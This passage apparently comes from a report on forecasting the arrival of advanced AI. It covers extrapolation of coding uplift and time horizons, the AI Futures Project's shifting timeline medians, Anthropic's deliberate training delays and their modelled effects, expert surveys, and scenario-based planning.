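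The required horizon was so uncertain that the group looked for other quantities to extrapolate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That gives

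5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months,

or a date of May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range that METR had measured in a study it considered biased downward, the date would be a year later. Uplift therefore has a clearer threshold than time horizon but a less certain starting value. Methods based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the parameters for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be.

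The forecasters express more caution in their ranges than in their medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which leaves much more room for progress to stall.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even the most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by then. All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which can replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

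One of their methods was to keep only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In that group, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is less reliable because it comes from a few unusual simulations in a model that had just made a large error, for reasons the authors could not establish. METR's own estimate was also very uncertain.

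The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs Kokotajlo's median date for AGI as about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, 2027 by late 2022 and December 2030 at the start of 2026. The latest median summarises current evidence and could easily move by years again.

### Deliberate interruptions

Companies and governments can also break a trend on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

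The AI Futures Project's dates leave out such decisions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the authors had never agreed whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention, and that from August they would forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but turns them into conditional ones. Suppose that an AI milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date at full speed and a 20% chance with a slowdown, and that the chance of a slowdown is one in three. The overall probability is then

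(2/3 × 60%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 47%.

Anyone who quotes the 60% as a prediction of what will actually happen has assumed that nobody will act on the warning.

The August version of the model also simulates training runs explicitly, which lets the group estimate the effects of particular delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these medians:

| Interruption | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
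|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland reports only that Anthropic's six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues, and the delayed training run can use whatever researchers learn in the meantime. Stopping all research for six weeks would presumably set back dangerous capabilities by much longer, although companies could keep accumulating chips.

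The single delay is a small downward jump in the trend. A waiting period applies to every new model, so it acts more like a change in slope, and its effect grows as long as the rule remains in force. The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers apply them consistently throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

### Extrapolation, scenarios and judgement

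Extending a trend line can give an accurate forecast when the target is exact and close. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how a 1995 AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Kasparov in 1997. That forecast covered only two years and used a rating scale that everyone accepted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked experts how to forecast AI more generally. The experts found statistical methods the most promising but thought that human judgement could usefully supplement them.

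RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar view in its review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review treats trends in computing, investment and the returns to larger models as useful evidence. But the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are known, so nobody can say how reliable its methods are for AGI.

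Expert surveys do not solve this problem. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116 in the same survey, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Part of the 69-year gap may reflect the time employers would take to adopt the machines, but Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Experts can help most with questions that the trend leaves open, such as which threshold matters and what might interrupt growth.

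Scenarios let people plan for an event without first agreeing on its probability. Defence planners do this for a war over Taiwan, and Sarma and colleagues recommend doing the same for early AGI. Forecasters can also use a detailed scenario to measure the pace of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their own scenario and found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Forecasters can use such comparisons to adjust dates as evidence arrives, but only while events roughly follow the scenario.

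Sarma and colleagues also recommend choosing in advance which observations should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They want monitors to follow several indicators closely enough to detect a break in the trend instead of only extrapolating it. If progress continues at METR's latest pace, annual reviews would be too slow, because time horizons would grow tenfold between reviews.
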